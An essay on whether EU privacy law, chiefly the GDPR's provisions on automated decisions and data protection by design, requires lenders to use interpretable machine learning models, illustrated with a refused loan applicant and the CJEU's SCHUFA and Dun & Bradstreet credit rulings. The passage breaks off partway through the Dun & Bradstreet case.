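# Human interpretability as a design requirement for machine learning under privacy law

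## What privacy law says about automated decisions, and what interpretability means

Human interpretability as a design requirement means that developers should build a machine learning system so that other people can understand how it reaches its results. Privacy law is relevant because organisations now let such systems make decisions that clerks or managers used to make. For example, a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. She enters her income, rent, debts and address, and a few seconds later the site tells her she has been refused. No bank employee has looked at her application. She writes to the bank to ask why it turned her down.

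The bank's answer depends on what it can tell her, given how its software works, and on what the law requires it to tell her.

### How a model comes to refuse a loan

In machine learning, a program derives the lending rules from records of past loans, instead of a person writing them by hand. The bank might have fifty thousand records, each containing facts about a borrower and whether they repaid or defaulted. Each kind of fact (income, years at the current address, number of missed payments) is a *feature*. A training program searches for a formula that predicts the outcome from the features. Typically it starts with a poor formula, compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, adjusts the numbers in the formula to reduce the errors, and repeats this thousands of times. The finished formula is the *model*. Engineers test it on past loans that they kept out of the training, and if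 the predictions hold up, the bank uses it on new applicants. The model calculates each applicant's probability of default, and if that is above a cut-off the bank has chosen, the website shows a refusal.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, point out that standard methods search for reliable correlations, which help to predict new cases, without establishing why the correlations hold. A postcode may carry weight in the model because people who lived there defaulted more often, but the model contains no explanation for those defaults because the training records don't include one.

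Some models are nonetheless easy to read. The simplest useful kind adds things up:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the applicant's value for one feature, each w is a weight set during training, and b is a starting value. A higher score means a higher predicted risk. If the weight on missed payments is 0.8, each additional missed payment adds 0.8 to the score, whatever else is in the application. A points-based scorecard works the same way but uses round numbers. A short rule list is even simpler. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year, then refuse anyone else whose debts exceed half their annual income, and lend to everyone who remains. The applicant could check her own case against that list by hand.

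An *ensemble* combines many models into one. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions that the training program built from a different sample of the records. A tree that asks six questions in a row can end in 64 different places, so five hundred such trees have up to 32,000 endings, and a loan application reaches one ending in each tree. Anybody can read a single tree, but if the forest's average leads to a refusal, the bank has no single path through the questions to read out to the applicant.

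A *neural network* passes the features through layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, applies a nonlinear function (commonly one that turns negative values into zero) and passes the result on. A very small network, with 20 features, two layers of 100 units and one output, already has 12,301 trained numbers. The bank's engineers can print out every one, but they learn little from them because the effect of one feature on the output runs through thousands of weights and changes with the values of the other features. Goodman and Flaxman call neural networks perhaps the biggest challenge for anyone who wants to explain a prediction. They also assume that models that can represent richer patterns are harder to interpret. Benchmarks can measure whether a lender gives up much accuracy by choosing the readable model.

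### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An *interpretable model* is one whose own workings a person can follow, such as the rule list above. A *black-box model* is one whose workings a person can't follow, either because they are too complex or because the owner keeps them secret. A rule list that the bank refuses to show is a black box to the applicant but not to the bank. Interpretability also comes in degrees. A rule list gets harder to follow as it grows, and nobody could keep three thousand rules in mind at once.

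A bank that uses a black-box model can still send the applicant a *post-hoc explanation*, produced by running a second procedure on the finished model. For example, the procedure may feed in many slightly altered copies of her application and record how the prediction changes. The explanation may be a *feature attribution*, which assigns each feature a share of the responsibility for the output, or a *counterfactual explanation*, which identifies a change to the application that would have turned the refusal into an approval. An interpretable model can itself serve as the explanation of its decision, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. The *faithfulness* of a post-hoc explanation is the degree to which it matches what the model computed.

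Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *global* explanation describes which features the model uses and which of them matter most across all applicants. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as this woman's refusal. An accurate global explanation ("we consider income, debts and payment history") could still leave her with no idea why she was refused. A local one ("your two missed payments in March tipped the result") would tell her why, but would reveal very little about how the bank treats everybody else. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) assigns global explanations to the period before a decision and local ones to the period after it.

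### What the GDPR provides

The main privacy statute in this debate is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, the applicant is the *data subject*, the person whom the personal data concern, and the bank is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The debate over explanations developed around the original wording, but the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation on 19 November 2025. *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the proposed changes marked in the text.

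Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must put safeguards in place. Under Article 22(3), these must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not contain the word "explanation". Where a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down its own safeguards.

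Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer weighs the model's score with other factors and makes her own decision, it does not apply. It can still apply if she approves the model's result without assessing it. The older law also used the word "solely", and Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, read it as covering decisions that are formally made by a person but that no person has actively assessed.

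Where a solely automated decision is involved, Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The articles differ in when the duty arises and who must act first.

- Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant herself. The bank must inform her at that moment, unasked, which for an online loan means alongside the application form, before there is any decision to talk about.
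- Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau. The bank must inform her within a reasonable period, and within a month at the latest.
- Article 15 is a right of access. The applicant may ask, including after a refusal, and the controller has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. She relied on Article 15 in the dispute that followed, which reached the Court of Justice as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

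Article 12 requires all these communications to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language, and normally free of charge. A printout of 12,301 weights would probably not meet that standard.

Under Article 25, titled "data protection by design and by default", the European Union requires controllers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the principles of data protection into effect. The duty applies both when the controller is choosing its means of processing and during the processing itself. It is flexible, since the controller may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risks to people. The article's examples are pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes) and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs). It does not mention models or explanations.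 It binds the controller but not the company that sold the controller its software.

### Recital 71, and why a recital binds less

The word "explanation" is missing from the GDPR's articles on automated decisions, but it appears in the recitals, the long preamble of numbered paragraphs in which the European Union (2016) gave its reasons. Recital 71 accompanies Article 22 and gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of what the article is about. Like Article 22(3), it says that safeguards should include human intervention, the chance to express a point of view and the chance to challenge the decision. It adds "specific information" for the data subject and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", which is the GDPR's only reference to explaining a decision.

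Under Recital 63, the right of access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, but protecting these should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. Recital 78, which accompanies Article 25, lists transparency about the functions and processing of personal data among the possible design measures. It also says that the makers of products and software "should be encouraged" to keep data protection in mind, but it does not impose a duty on them to do so.

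A recital has less force than an article because the two serve different purposes. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU legislation, describes the articles as the legislative part of an act. It says recitals state the reasons for the articles in non-mandatory language and "shall not contain normative provisions". This is why Recital 71 uses "should" where Article 22 uses "shall". Recital 71 is oddly drafted by that standard, because it goes beyond giving reasons and adds safeguards that Article 22 does not list.

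The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 1998 that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the actual provisions. A Swedish court had asked whether a recital in the preamble that warned against "impairment of the pedigree" allowed a member state to ban the semen of Belgian Blue bulls that another state had approved for breeding.

Recitals can still help courts interpret the articles. The official notes to the United Kingdom's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe the usual method of reading EU legislation, which is to start with the words of the provision and, if they are ambiguous, look for its purpose, using the recitals as one source. So Recital 71 cannot give the loan applicant a right that is not in the articles, but it can influence how a court reads an ambiguous article, and the phrase "meaningful information about the logic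 involved" is quite ambiguous.

### The law before the GDPR

The Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) already gave people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, such as those about creditworthiness, and a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in them. Bygrave traces the restriction on automated decisions to a French statute of 1978. He also infers from the right to know the logic that decision-makers must be able to understand the automated steps themselves and must keep documentation of them. The design duty is newer. According to *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Article 25 has no exact equivalent in the Directive, whose closest passage was a recital mainly about security.

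### The question, and what the answer depends on

Put these pieces side by side and a question arises that no article answers in so many words. If the law entitles the loan applicant to an explanation, must the bank build or buy a model that people can understand? Goodman and Flaxman, writing in the year of the GDPR's adoption, thought that the regulation made human interpretability a pressing matter for the design of algorithms. For the law to make it a requirement worth having, four things need to be true:

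1. The law requires explanations of automated decisions, and not merely a general notice that a computer is involved. The GDPR's text and the rulings on it bear on this, as do statutes outside data protection, some of which are much more explicit.
2. Explaining a decision takes an interpretable model. If post-hoc explanations of black-box models are faithful enough, the bank can keep its neural network and attach an explanation to it. Technical tests can show how far they match the models.
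3. Interpretable models are affordable. They might cost the bank accuracy, and disclosure might expose its trade secrets or leak other people's data.
4. The explanations help the people who get them. An applicant might understand the reasons for her refusal and be able to act on them or contest them, or she might just come away reassured. Experiments with recipients bear on this, and so does the conduct of companies that already have to give reasons.

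## The argument that a duty to explain is a duty to design

Goodman and Flaxman took their paper to a New York workshop on human interpretability in machine learning in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. They wanted to convince engineers that a privacy statute had set them a technical problem. The argument takes up about a page, and they leave some of its steps for the reader to fill in. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

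1. Under Articles 13 to 15, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people owes them "meaningful information about the logic involved".
2. To give people that information, the organisation has to explain how its algorithm reaches decisions.
3. It can explain the algorithm only if a human can articulate and understand the trained model.
4. Humans can do this far better for some kinds of model than for others.
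5. Developers settle which kind of model they will get when they choose the algorithm.

Conclusion: developers who will have to explain decisions should take interpretability into account when they choose the algorithm.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a human must be able to understand the trained model, and Goodman and Flaxman offer little support for it beyond the remark that it "stands to reason". They say an adequate explanation should at least relate the input features to the predictions, so that someone could work out whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant, and which features matter most. But a person might be able to answer both questions without understanding the model. Goodman and Flaxman partly acknowledge this when they describe as promising other researchers' work on measuring the influence of each input with only black-box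 access, which means supplying inputs and observing outputs. The main objection to their argument starts from that observation.

Goodman and Flaxman also became less sure of the law. In the abstract of their workshop paper, they wrote that the GDPR "will also create" a right to explanation. They changed this to "will also effectively create" in an August 2016 revision, and to "may also effectively create" in the version published in *AI Magazine* in October 2017. By then they had also changed "will pose" to "may pose" in describing the law's large challenges for industry. In the meantime, a second group at Oxford had argued that the GDPR contains no such right. The published abstract is more explicit about design, however. In the workshop version, Goodman and Flaxman called on researchers to design algorithms that avoid discrimination, and in the published version they added that the algorithms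 should "enable explanation".

A doubtful legal premise weakens the argument but does not defeat it. A bank may use a lending model for years, and if it thinks a court could one day demand reasons for the model's decisions, it already has some motive to choose a model whose decisions it can explain.

### Why disclosure and plain language are not enough

Goodman and Flaxman borrow a distinction from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, which describes three barriers to transparency:

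- Concealment: companies deliberately keep their decision procedures from public scrutiny.
- Technical illiteracy: most people could not make sense of the code even if they had it.
- A mismatch of scale: a model is the result of mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions, and people do not reason that way.

Goodman and Flaxman think Article 13 goes some way towards removing concealment, because it obliges organisations to tell people about the processing. They were unsure whether it would also force companies to disclose their learning algorithms or training data. In their view, Article 12 addresses illiteracy by requiring intelligible communication. They link no article to the mismatch of scale, which they think affects how developers select and design algorithms.

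The bank example shows why. The bank can end concealment by publishing its model and overcome illiteracy by hiring someone who explains things well, and it can keep its neural network in both cases. But even if it publishes all 12,301 weights of the small network described earlier, its best engineer can't explain them to the refused applicant. The bank must then replace the model or find some way of explaining it from the outside, and Burrell's distinction does not determine which.

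### The discrimination argument

The other half of Goodman and Flaxman's paper is about discrimination. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, and under Recital 71 controllers should prevent discriminatory effects. But it is hard to decide what counts as using sensitive data.

On a narrow reading, the restriction covers only variables that record a sensitive fact directly, which makes it ineffective. A lender could comply by deleting the ethnicity column, but if minorities live mostly in certain districts, the postcode still carries much of the same information. On a broad reading, the restriction also covers every variable that correlates with a sensitive fact, which makes it infeasible because nobody may be able to find them all in a large dataset. Goodman and Flaxman cite consultants from Deloitte, who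 told a conference of actuaries that they could predict a life insurance applicant's health from sources such as shopping history about as accurately as a medical exam could.

They then show with a simulation that a lender can discriminate even when the records contain no prejudice. They generated artificial populations of 500 loan applicants, some white and some non-white, and gave everyone the same 95% chance of repaying. A logistic regression, a readable model that adds up weighted features, estimated the probability of repayment. The cautious lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was above 90%. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused them and approved the white applicants.

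A rough calculation gives the same threshold. Logistic regression works on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of repayment. For a group of n people, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is approximately

ln(p/(1−p)) − 1.96/√(n·p·(1−p))

With p at 0.95, the first term is 2.94. The lender's 90% threshold is 2.20 on the same scale, so the lender approves the group only if the second term is smaller than about 0.75. That requires about 145 people, or 29% of a population of 500. Suppose only 50 of the 500 applicants are non-white, and both groups repay equally often. The lower end of the interval is then about 84% for non-white applicants and about 93% for the other 450, because the lender has seen fewer non-white applicants.

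Goodman and Flaxman call this *uncertainty bias*. It arises when the data under-represent a group and the lender avoids risk. The simulation is convincing within its limits, but it only partly supports the case for interpretable models, because its model is already interpretable. The harm comes from the approval rule that the lender applies to the model's estimates. An auditor who could inspect the whole procedure would probably notice the problem, as would anyone who compared refusal rates between the groups, but an applicant who saw only the model's weights would not. If anything, the example suggests that developers should let others inspect the decision rule and the composition of the training data, whatever model they choose.

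### The second route, through Article 25

The argument so far begins with a person's right to information. Other authors begin with the controller's duty of data protection by design, which applies before anyone makes a request. This duty covers the principles listed in Article 5, including transparency. On this view, the bank should plan how it will explain refusals when it chooses its lending software, rather than wait for a complaint.

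Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, turn to design because they have little faith in individual rights. They warn of a "transparency fallacy" because they expect rights to explanation to work much like online consent, where people tick boxes without reading the terms. Most people, they argue, lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights. Algorithms also tend to harm groups, while each data subject has to enforce her rights alone. They would therefore put more effort into building better systems from the start.

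Besides Article 25, Edwards and Veale rely on Articles 35 and 42 of the GDPR. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins, and its examples include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. That example omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22, so a bank can't avoid the assessment just by having a loan officer make the final decision. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the bank must consult the data protection regulator, which can ban the system. Article 42 provides for voluntary certification, which Edwards and Veale think certifiers could use to encourage more "scrutable" algorithms, with different standards for each sector. They credit a colleague, Tristan Henderson, with suggesting that a certifier might be given the power to demand explanation facilities, which would make it unnecessary to settle whether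 Articles 15 and 22 require them.

They think these provisions may lead to more explicable systems, but they do not argue that Article 25 obliges anyone to use an interpretable model. They also expect some of the provisions to go wrong, since privacy seals have a poor record and impact assessments can turn into form-filling.

Several other legal scholars have connected explanation with design, for different reasons:

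- Mireille Hildebrandt, as Edwards and Veale describe her work, is concerned with people's ability to anticipate how a system will "read" them, so that they can change their behaviour in response. Edwards and Veale link this to systems that have deliberate points at which users can question and explore them. Online tools that let people try out what their credit score might be are a simple example.
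- Margot Kaminski, whom Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, quote, finds several layers of transparency in the GDPR. She ties the transparency that individuals receive to their rights to contest decisions and to have data corrected or erased. It follows that an explanation should contain what a person needs in order to use those rights.
- Bryan Casey, Ashkon Farhangi and Roland Vogl go further on the legal point. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, they cite European data protection authorities to argue that audits and data protection by design are what give a right to explanation its substance.
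- Emre Bayamlıoğlu, in the same account, starts from the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3), and would judge any form of transparency by how much it helps people to do so.

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argues for *contestability by design*, which means that developers should prepare for human intervention and challenge throughout the making of a system, whereas people usually think of intervention as a remedy for a decision that has already gone wrong.

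In a contestable system, the bank might keep a copy of the data it used to assess the loan applicant and of the version of the model that scored her. She could see and correct the data, and the bank could then run her application again. If she still objected, a reviewer with the authority to reverse the refusal would consider her objection. A bank could do all this with a neural network. But if she accepts that the data are right and objects to the weight the model gave them, a reviewer who can't follow the model has little basis for agreeing or disagreeing with her. Contestability therefore gives the bank a reason to prefer a readable model, but does not require it to use one.

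Article 25 supports the argument only to about this point. Gyevnar and colleagues consider it a mistake to read broad transparency requirements as engineering instructions. They want developers to ask which design decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve. They were discussing the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, but their advice suits Article 25 at least as well, because Article 25 lets controllers consider the state of the art and the cost.

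### How systems engineers took up the claim

By 2019 the argument had reached people who build databases and cloud services. In *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems Under GDPR*, Shastri, Wasserman and Chidambaram (2019) list common engineering practices that conflict with the regulation, such as storing data forever and hiding breaches. The sixth is "making unexplainable decisions". They report Goodman and Flaxman's view that Articles 15 and 22 and Recital 71 establish a right to explanation, and that human interpretability "should be a design consideration" for machine learning systems. They also report the opposing view, that the GDPR falls short of creating such a right, and do not choose between the two.

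*GDPR Anti-Patterns* (Shastri and colleagues, 2019) repeats the passage almost word for word but replaces "sin" with "anti-pattern", its term for a practice that serves its original purpose well but violates the GDPR. That seems a fairer description of a black-box lending model, since banks adopt such models because they predict well. The paper's example, the use of the COMPAS software to predict reoffending in the courts, is less apt because the courts best known for using COMPAS are American and outside the GDPR's reach. The paper also mentions a more relevant set of complaints, which the campaign group NOYB filed in January 2019 against eight streaming services, including Netflix and Spotify, alleging that their recommendation systems violated Article 15.

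A "design consideration" is much weaker than a requirement, because an engineer can weigh interpretability against speed and accuracy and decide against it. Shastri and colleagues prescribe no mechanism for eliminating unexplainable decisions, and they note that the GDPR is vague about technical matters, so compliance may be a spectrum. They also don't make the Article 25 argument when they discuss explanation, and *The Seven Sins* covers that article under security. The two papers are good evidence that the idea had spread among engineers, but they add nothing to the argument for it.

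### Can a black box explain itself?

The argument so far assumes that explaining a decision requires a model that people can understand. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) deny this in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center convened the group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, who began by looking at when American law demands explanations from people.

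The law turns out to be uneven. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. In general, they find that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be of some use, and when there is reason to suspect one. (The GDPR is more generous on the last point, since the loan applicant can make a request under Article 15 without suspecting anything.) What the explanations contain is more consistent. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

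- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases come out the same?

People answer such questions without knowing what signals pass through their neurons, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no reason to require more of a machine. If a court wants to know whether race affected a loan decision, someone can resubmit the application with only the race changed and see whether the outcome changes. This test does not require looking inside the model, so the lender can keep its trade secrets.

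They propose treating the explanation system as separate from the system that makes the decisions. The explanation system produces a simple rule for the woman's case, perhaps "refuse applicants with two or more missed payments". The explanation is faithful if the rule and the model give the same prediction for her application and for slightly altered versions of it. Anyone who can run both systems can count how often the rule disagrees with the model and identify the cases in which it does.

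This directly contradicts the third step in Goodman and Flaxman's argument. The bank could owe explanations and provide them while its neural network remained as unreadable as before. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) similarly hold that explaining a decision need not depend on the public understanding how the system functions. Edwards and Veale note that researchers have generally kept explanation separate from reasoning since the expert systems of the late 1980s, because a bare trace of a program's steps meant little to users. In their later article *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they add that meaningful information about an algorithm's logic is "more technically possible than commonly thought", although they still doubt that it gives people a real remedy.

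I find the objection largely persuasive against the argument as Goodman and Flaxman put it.

A defender still has several answers, and the first comes from Doshi-Velez and colleagues. A doctor who wrote nothing down can usually still give her reasons if a patient sues, but a computer system stores information about its decisions only if someone has designed it to. If the bank has deleted the inputs, nobody can test how they affected the decision. The designers must also decide in advance which concepts the explanations will use, and train the system on examples of them. Nobody can find out which variables act as proxies for age in a dataset that never recorded age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that explanation therefore becomes "a question of system design". So a duty to explain is still a duty to design, but the bank can meet it by designing record-keeping and an explanation system,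 without changing the model.

One argument for keeping readable models is that their explanations are faithful. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a system to be explainable only some proportion of the time, which would allow more complex logic in the few cases that need it. That is a reasonable way to regulate a product, but it fits awkwardly with a right that belongs to each person. If a regulator accepted explanations that were faithful in 98% of cases, a bank that refused 50,000 people a year could give 1,000 of them the wrong reason. A short rule list avoids this problem because the rules themselves are the explanation.

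The errors may not be random, either. Edwards and Veale point out that a simplified account of a model leaves out the unusual cases, much as a trend line misses the outliers in a scatterplot. People often ask for an explanation because the result seemed odd to them, and they may well be the unusual cases. If so, explanations would fail most often for the people most likely to want them. Edwards and Veale raised this as a concern in 2017 and knew of no empirical research on it.

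Changing the applicant's race to test for racial bias reveals nothing if the model does not take race as an input but uses postcode as a proxy for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that organisations must be allowed to collect protected characteristics to check for proxies. But these are largely the special categories of data whose use the GDPR restricts, which brings back the dilemma Goodman and Flaxman described.

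The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the drawbacks of requiring explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues oppose a general duty to explain because it could push companies towards worse systems that are easy to explain, and they see no point in requiring a toaster to explain its assessment of the toast. But they suggest that society might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for an explainable loan approval system, because people could then verify that it does not discriminate.

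The defender's last answer is that Article 13 requires the bank to provide information before it has decided anything, so the bank cannot list the factors that led it to reject the woman's application and has to describe how the model works in general. Doshi-Velez and colleagues exclude that kind of description when they define an explanation as an account of how particular inputs led to a particular conclusion. The bank cannot produce a general description by probing the model one application at a time. It would need a model that people can understand as a whole, or at least an accurate summary of its model.

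## What the GDPR's text and the courts require

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles anyone to an explanation. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued against Goodman and Flaxman that it does not. They accept that the bank must tell the loan applicant roughly how its system works, but deny that it must tell her why the system refused her. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people do have a right to an explanation. The older objections still matter because the Court rejected one of them only in part, and its answers to the others determine what an explanation has to contain.

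### The case against the right

Wachter and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which cover how a system works, from local explanations, which cover a particular decision. The bank can explain its system before or after it decides, but it can normally explain a refusal only afterwards. Most people who spoke of a right to explanation meant a right to the reasons for a particular refusal, and Wachter and colleagues argue that no binding provision requires the bank to give these.

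The choice of model affects whether a general description of the system can also explain individual decisions. If a lender uses a simple linear model and discloses all of it, an applicant can in principle predict her own result before she applies. The same is true of a short rule list, which a bank could print next to the application form to explain every later refusal in advance. With a neural network, describing the system in general and giving the reasons for one refusal are separate tasks.

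Wachter and colleagues then go through the provisions that might contain a right to explanation. Article 22(3) lists the minimum safeguards without mentioning an explanation, and they consider the list unambiguous, so Recital 71 has nothing to clarify. They add that regulators can fine companies for breaching the GDPR, and that it would be unfair to fine a company for neglecting a duty that was not clearly laid down.

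The drafting history supports Wachter and colleagues, who infer from it that the legislators left explanation out of Article 22 on purpose. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed requiring an explanation in the article itself. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, suggested mentioning it in the recital instead, and the final text followed the Council. But it is unclear what kind of explanation the legislators left out. Parliament's amendment required a human to assess the case, and then an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". Recital 71 keeps those words. On that reading, a loan officer who reviewed a refusal would have to explain her own conclusion, and she might be able to do that without being able to explain the model's.

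Wachter and colleagues dismiss Articles 13 and 14 because these normally apply before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 is harder to dismiss because the applicant can use it after the refusal, so they rely on its wording. It repeats the phrases of the other two articles, and its "envisaged consequences" seem to be those of a decision not yet made. In the German version, the phrase means the consequences that the controller intends. They also point to Germany's older data protection law, which gave people one right to have the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision explained and another to know the "logical structure" of the processing. The German legislators would hardly have needed both if the logic of the processing already included the reasons.

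This is the weakest part of Wachter and colleagues' case. A bank can describe both the logic of a decision it has already made and what may follow from it, such as a higher interest rate elsewhere. They concede that the wording alone can't settle the matter, and they cite a 2007 Austrian decision that interpreted the logic to include the criteria and their weights. They also describe two ways a court might create the right. It could reason that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, or it could read the reasons for a decision into the "logic involved" in Article 15. They call the second route "plausible (but unlikely)".

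Their remaining objection is about the word "solely". All the provisions on automated decisions depend on Article 22's definition, and Wachter and colleagues feared that a company could escape it by having an employee nominally approve each result. Parliament had wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text omits "or predominantly". The danger was real under the old law. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that there had been no automated decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, because the agency's software had only done preparatory work for a decision that a human took.

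### Meaningful to the person who receives it

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, published later in 2017, thought that both sides had neglected the most relevant words in the regulation. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in their view that is a right to explanation, whatever anyone calls it. They make four points about how to read it:

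- The information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is human and presumably has no technical training.
- The test should be functional. Information is meaningful if it enables her to do something, such as contest the decision.
- There is a minimum. She must understand the decision well enough to exercise her legal rights, for example to work out whether she has a claim for discrimination.
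- Beyond that, the requirement should be flexible. A rule that every explanation must list the principal factors could keep companies from using neural networks that they can usefully explain in some other way.

The functional test is the most useful of these because it gives a court something to measure. Selbst and Powles accept that explanations also have intrinsic value, because people want to feel some control over their lives. But they think a right based on autonomy alone would do badly against concrete interests such as trade secrets. They also see little point in choosing between explanations of systems and explanations of decisions. If the woman needs to know why the bank refused her before she can object, even an accurate description of the system is not meaningful unless it enables her to object.

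Selbst and Powles leave companies free to choose their methods, but they also say that if certain technologies cannot provide what the law requires, nobody can lawfully use them unless the law changes. They thus derive a limit on models from the law without relying, as Goodman and Flaxman did, on the claim that only an understandable model can be explained. On their view, a bank may use any model it can explain well enough, but it bears the risk that it can't.

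Europe's data protection authorities took a similar view. The Article 29 Working Party, which then issued their joint guidance, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. It accepted that machine learning can be hard to understand but told companies to find "simple ways" of conveying the rationale for a decision or the criteria used to reach it (quoted in Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2018). Companies did not always have to attempt a complex explanation of the algorithm or disclose all of it, but the Working Party insisted that complexity was no excuse for providing no information.

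The guidelines leave unclear whether an explanation must address the individual case. They call for enough detail to let people understand the reasons for the decision, which suggests that it must. But they also call for general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", which would be identical for every applicant. If the bank tells the woman that payment history usually counts for more than income, she still doesn't know which of them led it to refuse her the loan.

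The authorities were clearer about token human involvement. The draft guidelines that Selbst and Powles quote require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. So a bank would still fall under Article 22 if an employee simply clicked "confirm" on every refusal. However, guidelines do not bind courts, and the CJEU had not yet interpreted the article.

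### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The CJEU (2023) considered the meaning of "decision" in a case that again concerned SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which elements it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

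If that were right, OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, because it had made no decision. The lender might owe her one but couldn't provide it, because lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at its scores.

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Article 22 applies to the credit agency if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. It also settled an old argument about whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only allows people to object to them. The Court held that the article prohibits them in principle, and that nobody has to invoke the prohibition.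 A credit agency therefore needs one of the article's exceptions, and the Court noted the German judges' serious doubts about whether the national law on scoring qualified.

The ruling greatly weakens the objection about "solely" for companies that sell scores. If the bank employee who signs a refusal nearly always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision. The reasoning also reaches beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner pointed out on the day of the judgment that organisations often use AI systems for preparatory work in much the same way.

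The limits are less clear, because "draws strongly" is a matter of degree and the case before the Court was an easy one. The Court did not say whether Article 22 applies if a bank follows the score in 70% of cases, or if the score is one of five factors a loan officer considers. A bank that gives its staff real discretion can still keep its lending outside Article 22, and its applicants then have no claim under Article 15 to the logic of the model that influenced the decision.

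The duty to explain can fall on the company that built the model, which matters for design because that company also chooses which model to use. Article 25 doesn't bind a firm that only sells software to a bank. But a credit agency runs the model itself, on data about people it has identified, and after SCHUFA it may have to explain the scores to them.

The judgment also contains the closest thing to a rule about models in either of the CJEU's credit cases. The Court held that where national law authorises automated decisions, the safeguards must include an obligation to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It took these requirements from Recital 71, where they are only things the controller "should" do. A well-tested neural network could meet them even if people cannot read it. The Court also took human intervention, the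 chance to express a view and the chance to challenge the decision from the recital, but it did not mention the explanation, which is listed in the same sentence.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

They supplied it fourteen months later in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the phone contract for 10 euros a month. The judgment calls the refused customer CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit.

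CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, but Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had told CK little about its method beyond saying that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. It showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

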